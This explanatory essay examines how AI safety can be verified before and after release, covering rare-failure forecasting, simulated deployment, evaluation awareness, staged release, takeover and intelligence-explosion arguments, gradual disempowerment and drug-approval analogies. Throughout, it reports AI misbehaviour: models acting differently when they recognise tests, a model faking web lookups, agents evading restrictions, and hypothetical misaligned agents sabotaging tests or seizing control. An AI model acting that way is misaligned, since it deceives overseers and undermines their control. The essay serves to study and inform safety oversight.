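The software therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long as it already has. An observer would have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before giving it an even chance of lasting a billion more.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would need more than a million years, on average, to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies running at once they would need 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought that testers of such expensive systems could rarely afford more than ten copies.

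AI developers have an advantage here, because they can run thousands of copies of a model and many queries take only seconds. Butler and Finelli allowed a similar exception for a system that receives one input a month in real use. If testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they could reach the required level in 16 days. But Butler and Finelli added that checking each answer often takes longer than producing it. That is a serious obstacle for AI, where a reviewer may need hours to decide whether a long program contains a hidden fault. An agent's task may also last for days.

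Finding and fixing faults improves software less as testing goes on. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Engineers find and remove the common faults early, so the remaining faults are rare. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and engineers can rule that out only by running the repaired software for a long time.

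A developer might argue that its methods have always worked before. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much confidence such a record justifies without other evidence. After n successes in n attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models, there would still be a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh is unsafe, even if it closely resembles the others.

They concluded that anyone who is very confident in such software after a feasible amount of testing must have been very confident before testing, and that there are seldom good grounds for that earlier confidence when the software is complex. The collider reviewers did have good grounds, because they relied on physics that other experiments had already tested.

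### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A pass-or-fail test discards information. A model that refuses a dangerous request today might comply once in a million attempts, and another request might succeed once in a hundred. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these differences to predict failures that had not yet appeared. Most of them worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They call the chance that a given query produces the harmful behaviour its *elicitation probability*. Their method has five steps:

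1. Draw a sample of perhaps 1,000 queries from the same source as the queries expected after release.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, either by putting it to the model many times or by calculating how likely the model is to write a particular harmful answer.
3. Rank the queries and keep the ten with the highest probabilities.
4. Measure how quickly the probability rises towards the top of the ranking.
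5. Assume that it keeps rising in the same way, and read off the probability for the riskiest query in a much larger number.

The fifth step relies on a regularity that statisticians have found in the extreme values of many kinds of data. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, then:

−log Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

C and k are constants that the researchers estimate from the top ten queries. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-10⁶ chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10⁴ chance. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, it reaches about 2.7 and then 1.8. The riskiest query in 10,000 would have about a 1 in 460 chance, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1 in 60. A tester who sent the 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly not have seen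 the behaviour.

Jones and colleagues estimated the chance of at least one failure by combining the forecast probabilities with the same formula used for cumulative risk over many decisions. They found that this chance can be high even when no single query is very dangerous.

They tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using another AI model to write 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk of the riskiest query in 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close and 34% were too low. They also gave a model 100,000 different sets of standing instructions to see whether any would lead it to choose power-seeking answers or resist being shut down. Those forecasts were off by about five percentage points on average.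 However, the model was answering multiple-choice questions, and it might behave differently when carrying out a real task.

An estimate that could be off by a factor of ten is accurate enough for a developer deciding whether to patch a weakness before launch. It is a poor basis for enforcing a limit of 1 in 20,000, because a risk estimated at that level could really be 1 in 2,000. The developer also has to know which behaviour to look for, and most of the experiments tested for one specific sentence or keyword. Jones and colleagues checked extrapolations of up to a thousandfold, but going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses would be a millionfold increase. They expect the method to extend that far but lacked the resources to check.

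The method also assumes that later queries resemble earlier ones. Jones and colleagues studied only growth in the number of queries, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and users may find new purposes for it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also used extreme value statistics to predict risk on unseen queries. It took both its "evaluation" and "deployment" queries from one pool of 309 questions, each in 25 paraphrases, so the unseen queries closely resembled the tested ones.

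### When real use differs from the tests

OpenAI has measured how well predictions based on past use match a new model's behaviour after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the team repeated the measurements on its real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and four releases. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its main forecasts before looking at the results.

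The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. OpenAI's usual test, which reuses difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was much less informative. When both methods covered a kind of misbehaviour and its rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the new method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual test. Overall, though, the new method did no better for GPT-5.4 than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many of them did.

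Williams and colleagues badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had looked something up. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the test setup and the real product. Without those differences, their worst error would have been about a factor of 2.5. For these models, then, small technical mismatches caused more forecasting error than changes in what people asked.

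The same data suggest that a single measurement at release goes out of date. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. OpenAI was changing the standing instructions and other settings during these periods, so users may not have caused the variation, but the rate they experienced still differed from the one at launch.

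Agents are harder to test realistically because their actions change the systems they work on. A fully realistic test would let an unreleased agent act on live systems, and could cause the harm it was meant to predict, as OpenAI's hacking test did at Hugging Face. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using records of earlier work, a copy of the code from the time and read-only access to some services. When a third model had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. However, this method depends on having records of similar work, and there are none for tools that do not exist yet.

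The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. The report concludes that understanding a system's risk requires studying how different people use it and what happens to them.

Attackers break the assumption of random sampling because they search for whatever works. Suppose one query in ten million gets past a model's safeguards. Testers who try 10,000 random queries have a 0.1% chance of finding one. An attacker who finds one can post it online, and everyone who copies it will succeed far more often than one time in ten million. Testers can search for weaknesses too, but Jones and colleagues point out that they may search in the wrong place, or find failures so unlikely that no user would ever encounter them.

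Rare failures are a problem even without attackers. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. Their method would probably miss it, because a simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including it. At a billion conversations a day, it would happen about 100 times daily.

### When a model recognises the test

Even a test with the right queries and tools can mislead if the model behaves differently in it than in real use. Researchers call a model's ability to tell the two apart *evaluation awareness*. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of tests and real use and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the strongest about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer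 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than older ones from the same company.

The difference was even clearer at OpenAI, where GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of traditional tests as tests, but gave that label to only 5.38% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py". It found the conversations that Williams and colleagues had simulated much harder to distinguish from real ones, which strongly supports their method.

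A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, that altered how much a model reasoned about its situation. Suppressing this reasoning increased covert misbehaviour, and adding thoughts about being tested reduced it, so awareness caused at least some of the good behaviour. Li and colleagues note that awareness could also make a model behave worse, if it believes that nothing in the simulation is real. Test results could then exaggerate the danger.

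The rule of three can be used to estimate roughly how much test recognition could matter. Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests, recognises 98.9% of them and always behaves well when it does. Only about 110 tests are then evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.03% to about 2.7%. This case is deliberately pessimistic, because OpenAI asked directly whether each record came from a test, while a model working on a task may never assess whether it is being tested.

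Developers often check whether a model mentions in its reasoning that it is being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often Beam made such remarks in safety tests and in real use. The rates were similar except in tests of whether users could talk the model out of its safeguards. According to the report, a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it, so this comparison can expose an unrealistic test but cannot show that a test is realistic.

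Making tests look more like ordinary use will help most with detecting ordinary failures. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that many of the dangers it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably do not give to models yet. Being given such a task would be evidence to a well-informed model that it was being tested, however carefully the test was built. Tests for the most serious harms are therefore likely to remain among the easiest for models to recognise.

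### Learning from a limited release

If tests cannot reproduce real use, a developer can give the model to a few users, watch closely, fix what goes wrong and then let in more people. This supplies much of the missing evidence, because the requests and tools are real and the users have time to adapt. OpenAI learned about its long-running model's failures from limited internal use, after its existing tests had missed them. Jones and colleagues suggest that their forecasts would also work better during use, since a developer could keep updating them with recent queries and estimate how much longer the model could run at low risk.

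Littlewood and Strigini considered a similar approach for other kinds of engineering. A series of small improvements, each left in operation long enough to build a convincing record, could in principle turn an ordinary product into an extremely reliable one. They thought this required designs in which the parts interact in simple, well-understood ways. In large software systems, a repair may eventually become as likely to make things worse as better. AI models are even less suited to the approach, because nobody can change one part of a model and be sure the rest will stay the same.

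Their formula also shows that a clean record is weak evidence that a much larger deployment will go without failure. If a model has worked without failure for its first 10,000 uses, an observer with no other information should give it a 50% chance of getting through the next 10,000. The chance falls to 1 in 11 if the next stage is 100,000 uses, and to about 1 in 100 if it is 1 million. A developer with good independent reasons to trust the model can be more optimistic. But one that relies mainly on the clean record should expect something to go wrong at each big expansion, and must be able to cope when it does.

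Finding a failure only after release is acceptable when the harm is small, people notice it quickly and the developer can undo it. If a chatbot tells some users the wrong refund policy, they will complain, and the company can correct the chatbot and pay them back. The company could learn a lot from a hundred such failures at little expense.

Staged release is much less useful if the first failure could be catastrophic. Before the failure, a clean record is only weak evidence of safety, and afterwards it is too late to learn. Minor incidents sometimes give warning. If an agent evades a restriction in order to publish a harmless file, it has shown that it might evade one that matters more. But a catastrophe can happen without a smaller failure first, and people may grow used to warnings, as NASA did with damage to the Shuttle's rubber seals.

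A short trial will miss harm that takes years to appear, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Early users may also be unusually trustworthy, since companies tend to choose people they know. The developer of an open-weight model could offer a hosted version first, but would learn little from it about the altered copies people might make after downloading the weights.

Harm can also be too thinly spread for anyone to notice. Suppose that 1% of people go through a certain kind of crisis each year, and that using a chatbot raises this to 1.1%. That would mean 500,000 extra crises a year among 500 million users. Researchers would need to follow about 160,000 users, and as many similar people who did not use the chatbot, to have a good chance of detecting the increase. In a pilot with 10,000 users, the expected number of crises in a year would be 110 instead of 100, a difference that could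 easily be chance. A company that relied on complaints from the pilot probably would not hear about most of these crises.

When neither testing nor limited release can show that software is reliable enough, engineers can reduce how much depends on it. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidance from 1991 that nuclear operators should never assume a safety program fails less than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. A plant that needs better protection than that must have a separate safety system. An AI developer could likewise restrict what an agent can access, or have a second system check its actions. But backups do not always fail independently. When separate teams wrote programs for the same task, the programs tended to fail on the same difficult inputs, so combining them helped much less than multiplying their failure rates would predict. A monitor built from the same kind of model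 as the agent it watches could also fail on the same inputs as the agent.

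## Could a single AI decision still be irreversible?

A staged release helps only if people survive the first serious failure and can learn from it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that people will not survive the first serious failure of a sufficiently advanced AI. If they are right, AI development includes a step like the Trinity test, however many smaller steps come before it.

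### The argument that there is only one attempt

Developers try to *align* an AI system, which means training it to pursue the goals they intend. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that developers must do this before the system is powerful enough to kill everyone, but the alignment has to hold afterwards. Their argument has three premises:

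1. The cost of failure changes sharply. Below some level of ability, people survive whatever damage a misaligned AI does. Above it, a misaligned AI can take control of the world.
2. An AI above that level is in a situation that nobody could test beforehand, so methods that worked on weaker systems may fail.
3. Nobody can recover from a failure above that level, because people would be dead or powerless.

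Together these premises imply that humanity gets one attempt. To conclude that the attempt will fail, Yudkowsky and Soares also need the claim that developers understand AI too poorly to get it right the first time.

They explain the difficulty of testing by imagining that you are considering making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town, but this would reveal little, because the townspeople could still beat him up and deny him the job. Developers could similarly trick a weak AI into believing it could seize power, but an AI that falls for the trick differs from one that has built a real weapon or escape route and understands it in detail. Having several superintelligences police one another would not avoid the problem, because that arrangement would also have to work the first time.

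Models' ability to recognise tests gives this premise some support, but hiding a plan to take over the world would require much more than recognising an exam-style question.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the sharp change in consequences with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started under the stands of a Chicago sports ground in December 1942. Splitting uranium atoms release neutrons, which split more atoms. The pile of uranium and graphite only gets warm if each generation of neutrons is smaller than the last, but the reaction keeps growing if each is larger. According to their *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, Fermi raised the ratio between generations to 1.0006, and radioactivity then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a roughly 16,000-fold increase, before he shut the reactor down. They say it would have exploded at a ratio of about 1.0065.

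Fermi started a self-sustaining chain reaction by adding bricks and pulling out a control rod, so a gradual change had a sudden effect. The argument that we get only one attempt therefore doesn't require AI ability to jump overnight. Fermi also succeeded on his first attempt because he knew the rules that governed the reaction. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb didn't know all the rules that governed theirs, and they wrongly expected one form of lithium in the fuel to stay inert.

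The reactor also shows how experience below a threshold can help. Someone with the right theory can measure a small pile and work out how much larger it can safely get. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers are far from having such a theory.

### Which premises do the critics reject?

OpenAI's main disagreement is over whether lessons from weaker AI systems carry over to stronger ones. According to *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual work, to arrive suddenly. It now considers the first AGI one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks developers can make each system safe by learning from the one before, an approach it calls *iterative deployment*. An older OpenAI statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, adds that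 a gradual transition lets people and institutions adapt while the stakes are relatively low. This argument assumes that the harm from failures will also grow gradually.

OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also expects that some future models may be too risky to release in the usual way. It might test these models in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release only the technologies the models develop.

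OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports both sides. Limited use of its long-running model revealed failures, which OpenAI took as further evidence for iterative deployment. But this model got around barriers where earlier models had given up, so experience with those models had not been enough.

Expecting gradual progress is no reason to be less careful. OpenAI described its cautious release of GPT-2 in 2019 as suited to a world where AI advances in sudden jumps. Miles Brundage, a former policy lead at the company who was closely involved in discussions of that release, disagreed (Fortune, 2025). He pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons at each one, which is what it now calls iterative deployment.

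In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, a MIRI researcher argues that what forecasters call continuous progress, meaning progress that follows the existing trend, can be predictable and still move too fast for anyone to correct mistakes. OpenAI expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s, which the researcher takes to mean centuries of change in a few years. This reading goes too far, because OpenAI wrote only that the transformation would start within a few years. The basic objection still holds, because iterative deployment works only if people can find and fix a fault in one system before the next one makes that fault far more dangerous.

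In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book, Clara Collier argues that if progress is continuous, even if it is relatively fast, developers will have more than one attempt, because today's systems will have enough in common with later ones for developers to learn something from studying them. She thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's argument needs a sudden leap in ability, which they barely defend. Yudkowsky replied that his argument does not depend on a leap. The reactor example supports him on how bad a failure could be, but it does not show that lessons from weaker systems will stop applying.

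*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a rebuttal of Collier's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a weaker AI's failed takeover attempt might provide useful information, but nobody would yet have experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. Collier replied by questioning whether a single level of ability separates the two. Taking over the world might require advances in biology that depend on slow experiments, and success would also depend on how people and other AI systems responded. She expects a wide range of ability in which AI systems outperform human experts but cannot seize control alone, so she rejects the idea that the harm from a failure would increase sharply at one point. She accepts that the chance of superintelligence killing everyone is unacceptably high, but objects to the book's certainty.

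*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* accepts that AIs might try to take over and fail. An AI with a 10% chance of success might try anyway because it expects more powerful rivals later. A failed attempt would warn people, but an AI with a 95% chance of success would still be in a new situation.

Much of this disagreement remains even without a sharp threshold, because one decision can account for most of the cumulative risk even when the danger grows in steps. Suppose four successive AI systems each try to take over, with a 1%, 5%, 10% and 50% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 58%, but it would be only 15% without the fourth. But developers would have seen three attempts fail before they built the fourth system, and could have stopped. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they would. Transformer's *Book Review* quotes their image of AI companies climbing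 a ladder in the dark, where every rung but the top one brings five times as much money.

The most optimistic reply is that lessons from today's AI will still apply to superintelligence. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, has suggested that alignment may be only as hard as inventing the steam engine. A commenter on *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* takes him to mean that today's training and testing methods, or others about as hard to develop, might keep working up to that point. OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour, which were usually within a factor of five of the real rates, offer modest support for this. But the forecasts covered ordinary conversations, in which a model had no opportunity to seize control of anything.

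Another criticism of the book, made in the company Mechanize's essay on unfalsifiable doom, is that Yudkowsky and Soares neither state their premises clearly nor offer a theory that data could disprove. This is a good reason to doubt their certainty, since success with weaker systems could never count against their theory. But a danger that appears only above a certain level of capability could be real even if nobody can safely test for it.

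### Automated research as a route to abrupt change

The case for gradual correction depends on how quickly new systems arrive. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, consider what would happen if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. They use *intelligence explosion* to mean a speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Better AI systems would act as a larger and faster research workforce, which would produce still better systems.

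Improvements also get harder to find, which slows progress down. Chan and colleagues compare the two effects in a simple model:

growth rate of software quality ∝ A^(λ − β)

A is the quality of AI software, λ measures how much extra research labour speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find. The ratio λ/β is called *r*. Once AI systems do all the research, progress accelerates if *r* is greater than 1 and fades if it is less than 1.

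Historical data on three fields of AI research give averages of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With those values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the ninth takes about two weeks, and all nine take about 17 months. By then, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start. A reviewer who checked every three months would see less than one doubling in the first three months and about four in the last three.

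Chan and colleagues do not predict that this will happen. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, but for two of the three fields the plausible range extends below 1, where progress would fade. The data also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, which may have made research look more productive than it was. If experiments need to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests better software alone could not cause an explosion. A training run can also take three months or more. Others expect a milder effect. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the philosopher William MacAskill says his best guess is three to five years' progress in one year after full automation.

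Even an intelligence explosion could happen without one obvious moment like the Trinity countdown. Chan and colleagues describe an extremely rapid series of decisions to train and deploy more capable systems. Each system might be only a small advance on the last, as OpenAI hopes, but developers would have less and less time to learn from each one.

The critical decision could also be about who makes decisions. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) divide the automation of AI research into doing the work, reviewing it and deciding what to do next. They think companies have almost finished handing the work itself over to AI agents and are rapidly handing over review. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them.

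Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research consider handing over decisions to AI agents the most dangerous stage. A misaligned agent with that authority could approve the release of an unsafe model or steer research away from safety. If it also influenced training and sabotaged tests, its successor might inherit its faults without anyone noticing. Their summary suggests that companies are already handing over deployment decisions, but the evidence in the body of the paper shows people still setting the overall direction and approving major steps, while agents choose more of the experiments. The figures also come from companies that report voluntarily and measure automation in different ways.

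A company can take back a decision it has delegated, as long as its staff still understand the research and the agents do not resist. It might lose that ability well before any visible harm, through a change that looked like a way to reduce delays caused by people.

### Catastrophe without a single decisive event

Yudkowsky and Soares fear what Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls *decisive* catastrophes, in which an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. She contrasts these with *accumulative* risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

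She describes this process in four steps. An AI system causes a local problem, such as an error in data that other systems rely on. The problem spreads through the connections between markets, governments and infrastructure. Its effects then amplify one another. Eventually society crosses a threshold beyond which even a modest shock can bring it down.

Her illustration is set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, mass surveillance has made people afraid to speak, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Unstable financial markets crash, leading to riots. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate, so governments struggle to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks also begin to fail. Countries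 preoccupied with their own emergencies cannot organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

A healthier society might have recovered from the cyberattack, though it is abrupt and someone who saw only that day might call it the decisive event. Reviewers could have examined each AI product in the scenario separately and found no existential threat.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but weaker evidence for permanent collapse, because economies recovered.

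Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a possible catastrophe in which people permanently lose control of the institutions they depend on, without a takeover and while those institutions continue to run smoothly. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need their work and participation. If AI replaces human labour and judgment, institutions will need people less, and people will lose influence over them. Losses in one area could speed up losses in another, since those with economic power can shape politics and culture.

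Pensioners no longer work, but they vote, and governments pay their pensions. This doesn't show how a government would treat a population whose work it hardly needed, because pensioners live in countries that still depend on workers, most of whom expect to retire one day.

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to question two ways humanity might escape disaster. In the first, AI hits a technical limit before it becomes powerful enough to take over. Such a limit would not remove accumulative risk, because AI systems already in widespread use could keep weakening the institutions around them. In the second, a serious accident persuades people to ban dangerous AI.

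Vredenburgh doubts that accidents would give warning of every accumulative risk, and compares the problem to a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its difficulties did not lead to stricter rules. The system could withstand shocks until reserves became too low. Since the crisis, central banks have used stress tests to estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh thinks researchers should develop similar tests for society's vulnerability to AI.

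She also argues that decisive risk can build up over many decisions, since each slightly more advanced system adds a little to the chance of extinction. The *precautionary principle*, roughly, is that decision-makers should avoid policies with a significant chance of very serious harm. If they apply it to one AI system at a time, the added risk may always look too small to justify stopping, even though the principle would probably recommend caution about the whole series. The principle does not specify whether to assess each system or the series. A risk budget would settle this in advance, but someone would first have to choose the series and the period it covers.

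### When would separate harms reinforce one another?

Societies absorb many harms that never turn into a wider crisis. One way to compare the two outcomes is to suppose that each disruption causes an average of m further disruptions. As long as m is below 1:

total disruptions from one initial disruption = 1 ÷ (1 − m)

Suppose each disruption directly causes an average of m others. If m is 0.5, one disruption leads to an average total of two, including itself. The total rises to 10 if m is 0.9 and 100 if m is 0.99. Once m goes above 1, the chain can keep growing until there is little left to disrupt. Fermi's reactor followed the same arithmetic, so harms that accumulate slowly can also reach a sudden threshold.

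AI could raise m in several ways. If many companies use the same model, one fault can affect them all at once. Separate harms can also use up the same reserves, such as cash, repair crews or public trust, faster than people can rebuild them. The most worrying harms would damage society's ability to correct other harms, for instance if fake videos made people ignore a genuine warning. Spare capacity and independent backup systems would lower m.

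Job losses and disinformation would therefore become an accumulative risk only if each made the other worse, not just by happening in the same decade. For example, unemployment could make people easier to deceive, and the deception could then block policies that would have helped the unemployed.

Researchers could test whether society is losing resilience by measuring how many further failures follow each initial one and how long recovery takes. Resilience would be falling if shocks of similar size caused more follow-on failures and longer recoveries as AI use grew. If both measures stayed the same or fell, society would probably be absorbing the harm. Comparing industries that adopted AI at different times would help separate its effects from those of wars or recessions. A government could also switch off an AI service for a day to test whether hospitals and banks could manage without it.

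There is little evidence so far of society-wide reinforcement. Kasirzadeh offers a thought experiment, calls for simulations, and acknowledges that researchers do not yet know which early warning signs to look for. In the Hugging Face breach, agents made one another more dangerous, but the trouble did not spread to markets or governments. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days. These cases suggest that society can still absorb AI failures of this size, but they are little help in judging what reserves it has left. Low reserves were the hidden problem in Vredenburgh's banking example.

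### When should reviews take place?

One AI decision in a series may matter far more than all the others, and reviewers may be unable to recognise it in advance. If Collier is right that a takeover depends on how well people and other AI systems can resist, reviewers cannot find the danger point by testing the model alone. A training run might pass a successor model a hidden fault that causes no harm for months. In an accumulative catastrophe, the release that makes recovery impossible might be no more dangerous in itself than the hundreds before it.

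The competing views therefore lead to different schedules:

| Expected source of catastrophe | When reviewers need to act |
|---|---|
| The first AI able to take control | Before anyone trains a system that might have this ability |
| Faults that developers can correct as AI gradually improves | During each deployment, and before the next large increase in ability |
| Rapid automated AI research | Before a company hands more research or decisions to AI agents |
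| Many harms that weaken society | At regular intervals across whole sectors, even when nobody has released a new model |

Yudkowsky and Soares do not think a review would be enough. Collier reports that they want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. She says more mainstream AI safety organisations think such rules would be impossible to implement and would wreck the global economy. Anyone who thinks developers will get several attempts has good reason not to accept that economic damage.

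Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare before they know whether automated research will cause an explosion in AI abilities, because ordinary policymaking would be too slow once it began. They suggest considering independent evaluations before internal deployment and limits on how much AI abilities may increase in a given period. Such limits could leave time to correct problems even if nobody knew which increase would be critical.

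Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI, combined with separate bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings. The sector bodies would have to keep working through long periods without a major accident, when governments would be most tempted to cut their funding.

OpenAI hopes that more intelligent systems will help align superintelligence, though it acknowledges that this is unproven. The MIRI researcher replies that nobody knows whether AI will be able to solve alignment before it is able to cause a catastrophe. If the dangerous ability comes first, a developer following this plan could take an irreversible step while trying to build the AI meant to solve alignment.

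## Does approval before release suit a hazard that develops later?

Governments already have to decide when to review other products whose dangers can emerge late. A drug, a genetically modified crop, a nuclear plant or an aircraft can pass a review and become dangerous afterwards, or turn out to have been dangerous all along. Regulators in these fields use *approval before release*, a review that a product must pass before anyone may use or sell it. They combine it with some form of *post-market monitoring*, the organised collection of evidence of harm after approval, with power to restrict or withdraw the product. The rules differ in what can reopen a decision:

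| | What triggers a new review | Who must produce the evidence | What regulators can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines (US) | New signs of harm, from patients or follow-up studies | Mainly the drug company | Sales, but not the effects of doses already taken |
| Genetically modified organisms (EU) | Expiry of the approval, new information about risk, or a new purpose | The company that applied | Sale and use, though the organisms may have spread |
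| Nuclear plants | Ten years since the last full review, or a major event | The operator | Operation, though radioactive material remains |
| Aircraft (US) | A danger likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design | The manufacturer, which must also design a fix | Flights by any aircraft without the fix |

### Medicines

A drug company usually gives a new drug to a few people to find a safe dose, then to patients with the disease, and then to larger groups, often comparing it with another treatment. As in a staged release, more people take the drug only if the earlier results look good. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally bases approval on at least two well-controlled trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*.

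Even the last trials are fairly small. The Hospitalist reports that most of the trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. By the rule of three, a side effect that appears in none of 1,000 patients could still affect up to 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 people if a million take the drug. A side effect that takes a year to develop would not appear in a six-month trial.

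Nicholas Downing, Joseph Ross and colleagues measured how often drug safety problems emerge after approval. Brennan (2017) reports in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* that they followed 222 new drugs approved by the FDA from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) and FDA safety communications. They found 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 communications, which affected 32% of the drugs. According to Fricker, a medical reporter, the median time from approval to the first such event was 4.2 years.

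These results show that approval leaves important risks undiscovered and that later monitoring finds some of them. In Pharmacy Times' *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval*, Downing interpreted the number of new risks as a sign that the FDA takes lifetime monitoring seriously, but noted that many patients use a drug before its risks become clear.

Only three of the drugs (1.4%) were withdrawn, and a warning can leave a useful drug on sale with better instructions, so the results do not show that approval failed for a third of drugs. Because the study included only approved drugs, it could not measure how much harm the FDA prevented by keeping others off the market. A safety event happens only if someone notices a problem and the FDA acts on it, so the remaining 68% were not necessarily safe.

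Drugs that the FDA approved close to its deadline for a decision had more safety events. This may be because hurried reviewers miss problems, or because difficult applications take longer to review. Drugs given accelerated approval, which often rests on fewer and shorter trials, also had more events. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020, or 69%, had a later safety action. That figure is not directly comparable to Downing's 32%, because it includes every new warning on a label. At most 12 of the 52 drugs, or 23%, had any of the three kinds of event that Downing counted.

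The FDA has responded to the limits of trials by putting more emphasis on evidence gathered throughout a drug's life. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* found that 97 of the 110 new drugs approved from 2009 to 2012 came with at least one requirement that the company study the drug further after approval.

Drug regulators nevertheless have an easier problem than AI regulators would. The chemical in a pill stays the same, so trials can reveal at least some of its hazard, and most late surprises come from more patients, more time and new kinds of use. A hosted AI model can also change after release, and tests done before release cannot measure a fault that the developer introduces a year later.

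### Genetically modified organisms

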